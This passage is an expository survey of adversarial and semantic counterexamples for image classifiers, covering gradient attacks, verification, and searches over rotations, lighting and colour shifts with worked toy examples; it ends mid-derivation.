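# Semantic Counterexamples for Image Classifiers: Searching over Meaningful Image Changes Instead of Pixels

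## Image classifiers, pixel-level adversarial examples and counterexamples

An image classifier assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as *school bus* or *goldfinch*. Good classifiers match people on standard test photographs, but they can mislabel an image that is similar to one they get right. Sometimes the difference between the two images is easy to describe, such as a bus lying on its side, a lower sun, or snow behind a bird. If the changed picture still shows a bus but the classifier now returns a different label, the picture is a *semantic counterexample*. Researchers find such pictures by searching over the settings of the change, such as the angle of the bus. Most of the vocabulary and techniques come from an older line of work that searches over pixel values.

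### Scores, margin and gradient

A digital colour photograph is a list of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255, or between 0 and 1 after rescaling. A neural network turns this list into one score per class through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, using weights learned in training. $Z_k(x)$ denotes the score of class $k$ on image $x$, and the label $F(x)$ is the class with the highest score.

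If $y$ is the correct label, the *margin* is the correct class's score minus the best score among the others:

$$m(x) = Z_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} Z_k(x).$$

The classifier labels an image correctly if the margin is positive and incorrectly if it is negative. The distance to the nearest error depends on both the margin and how steeply the scores change as the image changes, so an image with a large margin can still be close to an error.

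The *gradient* measures that steepness. It lists a slope for each input value, which is the rate at which the margin would rise if that value alone increased slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes in a single backward pass through the network. Training uses the same algorithm to adjust the weights. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image, lowering the margin by raising input values with negative slopes and reducing those with positive slopes.

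### The smallest change that breaks a label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the search as a minimisation. Start from a correctly classified image $x$, the *seed image*, and look for the smallest change $\delta$ such that

$$F(x+\delta) \neq F(x),$$

with every pixel value staying in its legal range. (They also fixed in advance which wrong label they wanted.) The resulting $x+\delta$ is a pixel-level *adversarial example*. Finding the exact minimum is hard for a deep network, so they settled for an approximation, and it was good enough. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a misclassified version that was hard to tell from the original by eye.

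Random noise reduces a classifier's accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset until people could hardly read them, and a network still labelled 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size, chosen by a search, reduced accuracy to zero.

The size of a change is usually measured with a *norm*. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The max norm, written $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change to any single value. All images within a distance $\epsilon$ of the seed image form a *norm ball*, which for the max norm is a box. *DeepFool* (2015) defines a classifier's robustness at $x$ as the size of the smallest $\delta$ that changes the label. Most later work fixes the ball first and then checks whether it contains an error. A common limit for ImageNet, the standard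 collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is $\epsilon = 4/255$ in the max norm, which lets each value change by at most four of its 255 brightness steps. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robin that a network recognises with 98.23% confidence but mislabels after a change of this size. *Pixel-level search* is any search that may change each value independently, usually inside a norm ball.

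### A gradient attack on three pixels

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the expensive minimisation with a single step, the *fast gradient sign method*:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y)).$$

Here $J$ is the loss, the quantity that training reduces, and $\nabla_x J$ is its gradient with respect to the image. The step moves every pixel value by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. With two classes, the loss falls whenever the margin rises, so the step is the same as $x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x m)$.

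Take a grey image with three pixels, $x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.5)$, and two classes with scores

$$Z_A = 2x_1 + x_3, \qquad Z_B = 3x_2 + 0.55.$$

The scores are 1.7 and 1.15, so the label is A and the margin is 0.55. We'll suppose A is correct. The gradient of the margin is $(2, -3, 1)$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the step lowers the first pixel, raises the second and lowers the third, which gives $(0.5, 0.3, 0.4)$. The scores become $Z_A = 1.4$ and $Z_B = 1.45$, so the margin is −0.05 and the label changes to B.

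Each pixel contributed its slope times 0.1, and because the three contributions had the same sign, they added up to 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6. Of the eight ways to move each pixel up or down by 0.1, only this one changes the label. For $n$ pixels with slopes of equal size, the worst-case effect grows like $n$ and the typical effect of random signs grows like $\sqrt{n}$, so at 150,528 values the chosen step is about 388 times as strong as a typical random one. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this effect, in which many changes, each too small to notice, add up to one large change in the score. They tested it on a classifier as simple as the toy one, a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at $\epsilon = 0.25$.

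Deep networks are not linear, and the explanation fits them less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the networks under test bend more along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. Where the function bends, a single long step can overshoot. To see this happen, change the toy scores to

$$Z_A = 2x_1 + 40(x_3 - 0.45)^2, \qquad Z_B = 3x_2 + 0.15.$$

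The seed image has the same margin as before, 0.55, and the slopes have the same signs. But the third pixel does the most damage at 0.45, and a step of 0.1 carries it past that point and out the other side. Two steps of 0.05, with a fresh gradient before each, do better:

| | Image | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Seed image | (0.60, 0.20, 0.50) | 0.55 |
| One step of 0.10 | (0.50, 0.30, 0.40) | 0.05 |
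| First step of 0.05 | (0.55, 0.25, 0.45) | 0.20 |
| Second step of 0.05 | (0.50, 0.30, 0.45) | −0.05 |

At the second step the slope for the third pixel is zero, so that pixel stays where it is. A third step would push the first two pixels outside the ball, and the attack would clip them back to its edge. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced this iterated form, moving each value by one brightness level per step and clipping every time. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) started the same procedure from many random points in the ball. The procedure became the standard attack, under the name *projected gradient descent*. It also became the standard defence, because training a network on attacked images makes it harder to attack.

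Defended networks are harder to fool, but far from immune. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) uses four strong defended networks. The best of them labels 79.7% of a sample of ImageNet photographs correctly, and 62.3% when AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, may change each pixel value by up to 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports averages of 73.1% and 46.7% across the thirty defended ImageNet models on a public leaderboard. The defence also lowers these models' accuracy on unmodified photographs, by an average of 8.5 percentage points compared with ordinary networks of the same architecture.

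### Counterexamples, falsification and proof

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. It starts from a requirement, and for image classifiers the usual one is

$$\text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon: \quad F(x') = F(x).$$

The requirement covers an enormous set of images, and a single image that violates it, called a *counterexample*, is enough to refute it. A pixel-level adversarial example inside the ball is therefore a counterexample in exactly the verifier's sense. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) works out this connection in detail. It requires a counterexample to be an admissible input, lie close enough to the seed image and change the classifier's behaviour by enough to matter. Other choices of "admissible" and "close" lead to semantic requirements.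 The requirement above is also *local*, meaning that it concerns one seed image, so each new image has to be checked separately.

Searching for a counterexample is called *falsification*. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) describe the general method in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. The method, which engineers also use on aircraft and driving software, is to choose a number that falls below a threshold exactly when the system violates the requirement, and then minimise it. For a classifier, the margin is a natural choice, with zero as the threshold.

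A falsifier that finds no counterexample has not proved that none exists. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images and got tightly clustered results, but they acknowledged that isolated, much worse points might exist. Earlier attacks on published defences had failed because they were weak. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 of these defences in 2020, accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one, and more than 30 percentage points lower for eight, according to the summary in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026).

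A proof has to cover all the permitted images, but it can do so without listing them. One family of methods, which the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls abstraction-based, runs the network on a whole set of inputs at once. If the ball in the first toy classifier example is shrunk to $\epsilon = 0.05$, the first pixel is at least 0.55 and the third at least 0.45, so $Z_A$ is at least 1.55. The second pixel is at most 0.25, so $Z_B$ is at most 1.30. Every image in the ball therefore has a margin of at least 0.25, and the requirement holds. Such a proof is one kind of *certificate*. For a deep network, the verifier computes these bounds layer by layer. The bounds get looser along the way, and when they become too loose to show whether the requirement holds, the verifier splits the problem into smaller pieces and tries again.

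Neural network verification used to work only for tiny networks. The solver used in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) could check local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes. The yearly competition for verification tools now includes VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, with tasks that allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning tool proved 1,982 requirements and refuted 1,182 in the main track, which includes both image classifiers and other networks, such as aircraft collision-avoidance controllers.

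For six classifiers of small images, all trained to be provably robust, the same tool still left 2,994 of 60,000 questions unanswered after 1,000 seconds on each.

The competition's rules require a tool that reports a violation to supply the offending input. The organisers then run the network on that input themselves, so they can check the counterexample without trusting the method that found it. There is no equally simple test for a reported proof, and Ladner and colleagues list requiring tools to output their proofs as a longer-term goal.

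### Generative models and the number of directions

A generative model takes a short list of numbers and produces an image. Training adjusts the model until random lists yield pictures that resemble those in a large collection of photographs. The space of possible lists is the model's *latent space*, and neighbouring points in it usually give similar pictures. BigGAN, which was trained on ImageNet, takes 128 random numbers plus a second list that fixes the class, and returns a picture of 128 × 128 pixels. Reznik and colleagues searched over these inputs, using 130 adjustable numbers, for images on which two defended classifiers disagree. Such a search can reach only pictures that the generator can produce, so it cannot add arbitrary pixel noise to a photograph. However, ordinary training does not ensure that any single latent number controls a nameable property, such as the angle of a bus.

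Pixel-level search is not restricted to images that a generator can produce. A 224 × 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so small changes to it can go in that many independent directions. Small amounts of a thousand named adjustments, such as turning the object left, lowering the sun or thickening the fog, would span at most about a thousand independent directions in any mixture, less than 0.7% of the total. The remaining directions correspond to nothing that a person could name in the scene.

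Some pixel changes computed from gradients carry meaning. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the changes several networks produced for the same image revealed frog-like shapes. A change from one network is usually much harder to interpret. Even for the classifier of 3s and 7s, where the most damaging change is the sign of each weight, Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a person would not readily connect the pattern with the difference between a 3 and a 7. An engineer with such a counterexample knows that the requirement fails and has all 150,528 numbers that make it fail, but can't point to anything in the scene that caused the failure.

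## What makes an image manipulation semantic

A semantic search changes *manipulation parameters*, written θ, such as the angle of the bus or the density of the fog. The permitted values of θ form the *parameter space* Θ. A *renderer* R, which may be a graphics program, a simulator or a generative model, turns θ into an image, and the classifier F labels that image, giving F(R(θ)). The search changes the image only through θ, whereas a pixel-level search changes the pixels directly.

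### The search problem

Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, set this search beside the pixel-level one, which seeks the smallest δ with $F(x+\delta) \neq F(x)$. In the semantic problem, a change π to the parameters replaces the change δ to the pixels, and a norm ν measures its size:

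$$\min_{\pi}\ \nu(\pi) \quad \text{such that} \quad F(R(\theta+\pi)) \neq F(R(\theta)).$$

The requirement that such a π violates is *semantic robustness*:

$$\forall \theta' \in \Theta,\ \forall x,x' \in X:\ [\theta \approx_\Theta \theta' \,\wedge\, R(\theta)=x \,\wedge\, R(\theta')=x'] \Rightarrow F(x) \approx F(x').$$

Every setting close to θ must produce an image for which the model gives the same output as at θ, or nearly the same. For a classifier, this normally means the same label.

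The formula compares two outputs without using the correct label, so if a manipulation turned the bus into a truck and the classifier correctly answered "truck", the result would count as a violation. A semantic counterexample therefore also requires that the classifier label the seed image correctly and that the manipulation leave the correct label unchanged. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) includes the second condition in its problem definition, which is to find an image $x^*$ with $\Omega(x^*) = \Omega(x)$ and $F(x^*) \neq F(x)$, where Ω is the human vision system. Nobody can compute Ω, so in practice a tester limits θ and assumes that the correct label stays the same within that limit. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) makes this assumption for a 30-degree rotation, with a partial exception for questions about where things are, since rotating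 the image can change the frame of reference.

A photograph also comes without a θ. One solution is to estimate the scene's parameters from the photograph and re-render the scene, but the result may differ from the original. The street-scene renderer that Jain and colleagues used left visible artefacts, so they used re-rendered copies as their unmodified images. The other solution is to define the manipulation relative to the photograph, so that a rotation of zero degrees leaves it unchanged.

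The three-pixel classifier from the previous section shows how far the two problems can diverge. Its scores were $Z_A = 2x_1 + x_3$ and $Z_B = 3x_2 + 0.55$, and the seed image was (0.6, 0.2, 0.5). Let R multiply all three pixels by one number c, like a change of exposure. The margin becomes

$$m(c) = 1.7c - (0.6c + 0.55) = 1.1c - 0.55,$$

so the label changes once c drops below 0.5. *Lost in Fog* (2026), which tests driving models, uses c = 0.4 for the sudden darkness of a tunnel entrance. Here that gives (0.24, 0.08, 0.20) and a margin of −0.11. The first pixel has moved by 0.36. The earlier proof ruled out every counterexample within 0.05 of this seed image, and the proof is still right, but it does not cover the tunnel.

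If R instead adds the same amount to every pixel, both scores rise equally and the margin stays at 0.55 however bright the picture gets. The classifier fully satisfies this semantic requirement, even though a gradient attack fools it with pixel changes of 0.1. Robustness to a semantic change doesn't imply robustness to small pixel changes, or vice versa.

### What can supply the renderer

Five kinds of renderer are in common use. They differ in how many parameters they have and in what they leave out.

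| What supplies R | Number of parameters | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric formula | 1 for rotation; 4 with shifts and scaling; 6 for any affine map | A side of the object that the photograph does not show |
| Colour or lighting operation | Usually 1 to 3 | Shadows that move with the sun |
| 3D scene | A handful for camera and lights; thousands if shapes may change | Objects and materials that nobody has modelled |
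| Learned attributes | One per attribute | Attributes that the model did not learn to separate |
| Text-instructed edit | A phrase, plus a random seed | An exact amount |

The counts for geometric formulas come from *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015). An affine map may also stretch and skew the picture. These formulas move pixels around in a flat image, so rotating a photograph turns the road and sky along with the bus and leaves empty corners for the program to fill.

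A 3D scene makes it possible to rotate the bus without changing anything else. *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) fixes the object's shape and class and varies only the remaining scene parameters, which makes it much easier to argue that the label is preserved. Jain and colleagues also let their search move the corner points of the object's surface mesh. Each point has three coordinates, so a mesh of 5,000 points would add 15,000 parameters, none of which has its own name. Semantic search usually has few parameters, but the definition doesn't require this.

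For learned attributes, a generative model replaces the formula. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019) writes it as G(x, a), where x is the image and each number in a represents one attribute, such as the apparent age of a face. *CNS-Bench* (2025) similarly uses a diffusion model, the kind behind most current image generators, to gradually strengthen a disturbance such as snow, and tests more than 40 ImageNet classifiers on the resulting images.

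Text-instructed editing fits the formula least well. Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SeFaR*, test driving and rover models by sending an image and a prompt to an editing model:

$$\Delta(f, x) = \mathrm{EditModel}(x, \mathrm{prompt}(f)).$$

Here f is a named feature, such as the colour of the vehicle in front. The sum θ + π is no longer defined, because words such as "blue" and "truck" can't be added like numbers. The same prompt also gives a different picture each time, so ten were generated per image and feature. A tester could make R a proper function again by including the editor's random seed in θ, but the seed doesn't correspond to anything in the scene.

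Image editors also make unrequested changes. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports that results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt and that edits often altered the background. Newer editors still need checking. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), for example, marks the region that an edit should affect and requires little change outside it. Mozumder and colleagues used automatic checks, which found that an average of 93.4% of the edited images still met the condition they were supposed to preserve, such as a pedestrian in the rover's path. They inspected the worst-scoring group by eye and concluded that the checks had been too strict.

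### The colour-shift experiment of 2018

Hosseini and Poovendran gave an early example of a change that is huge in pixel terms and takes one sentence to describe. They worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, truck and ship. They rewrote each pixel's red, green and blue values as hue (the position on the colour wheel), saturation (how colourful it is) and value (how bright it is). Then they shifted the hue of all pixels by one number and the saturation of all pixels by another, and left the brightness alone:

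$$x_H^* = (x_H + \delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad x_S^* = \mathrm{clip}(x_S + \delta_S, 0, 1), \qquad x_V^* = x_V.$$

Shifting the hue of a reddish pixel (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) by a third of the color wheel turns it into (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Its red and green values each change by 0.7, or about 178 of the 255 brightness steps. A max-norm limit of a few steps excludes almost every image changed this way.

The search needed no gradients. It drew a random hue shift and a random saturation shift, checked the classifier's label, and repeated this until the first error or for at most 1,000 tries. The range for saturation shifts started at zero and widened with each try, so the search favoured images that kept their natural colourfulness.

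| Network | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy after the search |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Network that Mądry and colleagues trained against pixel-level attacks | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16 trained on colour-shifted images | 89.9% | 69.1% |

The first try fooled the ordinary VGG16 on more than 14% of the images. The second row is the most informative because that network had the best defence at the time against small pixel changes, yet it did hardly better than the undefended one. Training on colour shifts helped a lot, although Hosseini and Poovendran expected the retrained network to remain vulnerable to other semantic changes.

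These are worst-case figures for small 2018 networks, not error rates under one random colour shift. The evidence that colour shifts preserve labels is also limited to psychological findings that people name objects by shape more than by colour, and to sample images in which the objects are easy to recognise. Assuming that the label stays the same is reasonable for cats and trucks, but not for traffic lights.

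Hosseini and Poovendran shift the hue of every pixel by the same amount, and do the same for saturation. Shifting each pixel separately would also have kept the brightness fixed, but they rejected this because it produces visible noise. It would have required 2,048 free numbers per image instead of two, and no short description would have covered them. Hue is meaningful in both versions, but sharing the same shift across all the pixels makes the change describable.

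Current tools can be more selective. Mozumder and colleagues use their editor to repaint only the vehicle in front, and the repainted vehicle could easily appear on a real road.

### Nameable, physically possible or likely

The word "semantic" has several meanings in this literature. For Mozumder and colleagues, semantic features are attributes of a scene that a person can interpret, so a change is semantic if it has a name. Jain and colleagues want changes with a basis in the physical world, which they say are more likely to occur in reality. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, look for variation that separates real samples from each other, whether or not it has a name. Adding light snow to an image of a bus meets all three criteria, but other changes meet only some.

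A colour shift is easy to name, but rotating the hues by a third of a turn makes red things green, green things blue and blue things red, all at once. No lamp has this effect, so you would have to repaint the objects to produce it in a real scene.

**A one-degree rotation** is nameable, possible and very likely, since any camera mount can be slightly crooked, but most viewers would never notice it. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) shows a photograph of a horse that the AlexNet classifier labelled as a basset hound after an affine change too small to see. The rotation is still a semantic manipulation because θ describes it, whether or not a viewer notices. A small change in θ can also change some pixels a lot. One degree moves the corners of a 224 × 224 image by almost three pixels, so a corner pixel next to a sharp edge can go from black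 to white.

A person can describe where a printed sticker is and how big it is. But if an attacker has optimised its pattern, a 50 × 50 pixel sticker contains 7,500 freely chosen values. Searching over the sticker's position is therefore semantic, while searching over its pattern is still pixel-level search, limited to a small square. The sticker is physically possible in both cases, but how likely it is to appear depends on whether anyone wants to attack the system, which can't be determined from the image.

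Sources disagree about whether sensor noise is a semantic change. Niazi and colleagues write that noise of equal strength in all directions has no direct semantic meaning. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, class added noise as safety-related, based on an engineering checklist of hazards to computer vision. *Lost in Fog* ties noise levels to camera behaviour, from a standard deviation of 10 for ordinary sensor noise to 70 for a camera in very low light. The disagreement mostly disappears when we specify what the search controls. If the search chooses only the noise level and the individual values are random, an engineer can describe the result ("the classifier fails in low-light noise"). A search that chooses each noise value separately is a pixel-level search, even if the total amount of noise is realistic.

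A direction in a generative model's latent space becomes a semantic manipulation when someone looks at the pictures it produces and can describe what changes. Moving a seed image through the space may produce a series of believable pictures that differ in a way nobody can describe. *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation* (2020) proposes a criterion that needs no description: a change to one latent factor qualifies if it also causes errors on a number of other images of the same class. It is useful to know that a failure recurs across images, but recurrence is a poor test of meaning, because a single fixed pattern of pixel noise can also fool a network on many images.

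Only nameability fits the definition used here. The other two properties matter at least as much for safety, but they depend on roads, cameras and attackers, so a tester has to establish them separately.

### How small is a small change?

The semantic problem is to find the smallest π, which requires a way to measure π. This is fairly simple for pixels, because all their values have the same unit, but it is a serious difficulty in Θ. Jain and colleagues concede in a footnote that the parameters are not homogeneous, that no single distance clearly suits them, and that even the "+" in θ + π is doubtful for weather or backgrounds.

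Suppose a search finds two counterexamples, the first with ten degrees of tilt and 10% of the maximum fog, and the second with two degrees of tilt and 50% fog. With tilt in degrees and fog as a fraction, their ordinary $\ell_2$ distances from the seed image are 10.0 and 2.1, so the second is the smaller change. With tilt in radians, the distances are 0.20 and 0.50, so the first is the smaller change, even though the images are the same.

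Real test suites have the same mix of units. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) shifts exposure by 0.45 to 0.65 photographic stops, white balance by 1,000 to 3,000 kelvin, and the angle of a medical detector by 1.5 to 4 degrees. Even a single parameter can have an effect that isn't proportional to its value. In *Lost in Fog*, a scattering coefficient of 0.3 corresponds to about 500 metres of visibility and 0.7 to about 100 metres, so "ten percent more fog" means little unless we know which quantity changes by ten percent.

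One way out is to measure the effect on the image. Plain pixel distance won't do, as Fawzi and Frossard show with a simple case. Slide an object just far enough that it no longer overlaps its old position, or move it a long way and turn it as well: the pixel distance is the same. They propose to add up the small changes along the way instead. If γ is a path of settings from the seed image to the changed one, and $I_{\gamma(t)}$ is the image at point t on the path, the length of the path is

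$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \left\| \frac{d}{dt} I_{\gamma(t)} \right\| dt,$$

and the distance is the length of the shortest path. This gives rotation and scaling a common unit. It also adapts to the picture: turning a plain disc about its centre costs nothing, while turning a finely striped bus costs a lot. But the cost of their algorithm grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and the method needs a smooth path, so it has no answer for replacing a car with a truck.

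Hu and colleagues measured how much an image can change before people recognise its contents less accurately. They scored each change from 0 to 1 with a formula that estimates how much visual quality the image has lost. About 2,000 participants saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and said whether each one contained a car. For each of eight manipulations, the researchers found the score at which human accuracy fell significantly. On ImageNet photographs, this limit was 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for colour jitter. For frost on the smaller CIFAR-10 images, it was 0.61. Because the limits vary this much, the score is not a common unit, and each manipulation and kind of image needs its own limit. The formula does not apply to rotations at all.

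Niazi and colleagues derive the scale from the data. They take the 500 training images nearest to the seed image, find the directions in which these vary most, and measure distance along each direction in units of that variation. The choice is principled but awkward for testing. Photographs of overturned buses are rare, so this scale would tend to put an overturned bus very far from an upright one, and a search restricted to small distances would never reach it.

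Many testers give each parameter its own range. Jain and colleagues chose theirs after three people had independently inspected the images. For one of their attacks, they set the pose limit to 1.0 for VGG-16 and 3.0 for ResNet-50, so the results of that attack do not show which classifier is more robust.

Ranges are easier to defend when they come from the intended use, such as the tolerance of the camera mount or the worst visibility in which the vehicle may drive. Θ is then the set of all combinations within those ranges, and none of them may cause an error. This requirement can be stated without deciding how many degrees of tilt equal one unit of fog. However, the tester has to decide how to treat the corners of Θ, such as the thickest fog combined with the greatest camera tilt, because a search for the lowest margin may well end up there.

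## Searching over rotations, lighting and other explicit parameters

Once Θ is fixed, the tester has to find a setting in it where the margin is negative. When every parameter has a known meaning, such as an angle in degrees, four search methods are common. *Grid search* tries every combination of evenly spaced values. *Sampling* draws settings at random, or from a sequence that spreads them evenly. *Gradient search* uses the margin's gradient to find changes that lower it, as pixel-level attacks do. *Tree search* sets the parameters through a series of choices and mostly explores the branches that have produced the lowest margins so far.

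| Method | What it needs from the classifier | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Labels | There are more than a few parameters, or the errors lie between grid points |
| Random or evenly spread sampling | Labels | Errors fill only a tiny part of Θ |
| Gradient | Weights, and a renderer with usable derivatives | The margin is bumpy or flat |
| Tree | Labels or scores, depending on the version | There are too many parameters or possible moves |

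### Twenty pictures of a bus

Suppose the seed image shows a school bus, and the two parameters are the picture's tilt and brightness. The seed image is at 0° and 100%. The table gives invented margins for twenty settings.

| Brightness | −20° | −10° | 0° | 10° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 60% | −0.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
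| 40% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Grid search tests the pictures in the table row by row from the top left and finds the error at the eleventh, which has a tilt of −20° and 60% brightness. It would have missed the error if the grid had contained only the 100% and 40% rows.

A simple downhill search starts at the seed image and moves at each step to the adjacent cell (left, right, up or down) with the lowest margin. It moves to 10° (margin 1.5), then darkens the picture to 80% (1.1) and 60% (0.7). It stops there, at a *local minimum*, because all four neighbours have higher margins. The classifier still labels the image as a bus. Restarted at −10° and 80% (1.4), the search moves to −20° (0.6), then darkens the picture to 60% and finds the error. A restart at 20° and 40% would have led back to the same local minimum.

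The two downhill runs visited seven cells, compared with eleven for the grid. That count assumes that finding the slope at each cell takes no extra computation, which is roughly true with backpropagation. A tester who has to measure neighbouring cells to find the downhill direction needs sixteen pictures.

### Grids

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues compared three of these approaches on rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. Their grid combined 31 angles with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, for 775 settings per image. They tested a small network on MNIST digits and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, one for each dataset.

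| Accuracy | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random setting | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 settings | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Rotating and shifting a picture pushes some of it out of the frame, which might explain the errors. Engstrom and colleagues therefore repeated the test with black borders wide enough to keep the whole picture in view, on networks trained with such borders. ImageNet accuracy still fell from 73.6% to 15.4%.

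Training against pixel-level attacks did not help. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network with that defence fell from 80.2% to 6.0% under the grid, and the defended MNIST network ended at 1.2%, far below the ordinary one. Adding random rotations and shifts to the training images raised worst-case accuracy from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but only from 31.4% to 32.9% on ImageNet. Drawing ten random settings for each training image and training on the worst one worked better, reaching 52.8% on ImageNet. Having the classifier also vote over several randomly transformed copies of each input raised this to 56%.

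The 31 angles are two degrees apart, so the grid could miss an error at, say, 1°. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that, in the same kind of test, a finer grid of 7,500 settings lowered accuracy only slightly further.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, closed the gaps completely. Their tool, VeriVis, exploits the fact that pixel positions and brightness levels are whole numbers. If a program rounds every rotated pixel to the nearest position, many nearby angles give exactly the same picture, so it is enough to test one angle from each group. Rotations of up to two degrees either way still produce as many as 95,496 groups for an image 224 pixels wide and 225,552 for one 299 pixels wide. Changing the brightness by up to 100 levels takes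 only 200 settings. If all the settings pass, the result is a proof for that image and that manipulation.

VeriVis tested twelve manipulations on fifteen systems: six ImageNet classifiers, five commercial image-recognition services and four networks that steer a car. It found violations in all fifteen systems. For the classifier Inception-v3, an average of 45,643 angles per image within the two-degree range changed the label, about a fifth of the maximum number, but the test used only ten images.

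Pei and colleagues counted violations and did not measure accuracy loss. They came closest when they ran the classifier MobileNet on 100,000 ImageNet test images. MobileNet's accuracy was 70.7%, but its label stayed the same under every tested setting of median smoothing (a kind of blur) for only 28.5% of the images, and under every mirror reflection for 32.8%. These percentages include images that MobileNet labelled wrongly every time, so its worst-case accuracy was even lower than they are. Reflection changed the label on two thirds of the images with just three settings (left to right, top to bottom, and both).

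An exhaustive search is slow. Checking VGG-19 for rotation on one image took about twelve minutes on a laptop with a graphics card. The commercial services charged $0.001 per query, so a full rotation check would have cost up to $95 per image, and Pei and colleagues tried only the cheaper manipulations on those services. Combining manipulations multiplies the number of settings to check. Adding size, contrast and fog to Engstrom's 775 settings, with ten values for each, would give 775,000.

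### Random and Halton sampling

The cost of random sampling depends on how common errors are, and not directly on the number of parameters. If a share $p$ of Θ produces errors, the chance that $k$ independent random settings include at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a random setting causes an error with probability $p = 0.2$, ten tries will find an error 89% of the time. With $p = 0.01$, ten tries succeed less than 10% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 299 tries. Most images in the Engstrom study had few settings that caused errors, but a sizeable minority had errors at 20% or more of the grid points, so ten tries were enough to lower accuracy substantially.

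Errors can be much more common than that if Θ is very wide. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) placed 3D models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles, at random angles and positions in front of a virtual camera. For the median object, Inception-v3 classified 3.09% of the pictures correctly. Θ included every possible orientation and some very distant positions, so this figure doesn't show how often the classifier would fail on a road. Small changes also caused errors. When the classifier got a pose right, the smallest change in pitch that made it fail was typically about eight degrees.

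Random settings tend to bunch together and leave gaps. A *Halton sequence* avoids this by repeatedly subdividing the range. Its first values between 0 and 1 are 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and 5/8, which for an angle between −43° and 43° correspond to roughly 0°, −21°, 21°, −32° and 11°. The second parameter's range is divided into thirds, the third parameter's into fifths, and so on through the prime numbers, so that the parameters don't rise and fall together. The settings are fixed in advance and don't depend on the classifier's output. Adaptive methods such as cross-entropy sampling draw later settings near those that gave low margins. Testers have also tried cross-entropy sampling on a vision system for taxiing aircraft.

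### From pixels back to θ

A pixel-level attack computes $\nabla_x J$, which tells it how the loss $J$ changes with each pixel value. A semantic search needs to know how the loss changes with each parameter. Changing the parameter $\theta_j$ a little alters every pixel value $x_i$ at the rate $\partial x_i/\partial\theta_j$, and each of those alterations affects the loss at the rate $\partial J/\partial x_i$. The chain rule adds up the products:

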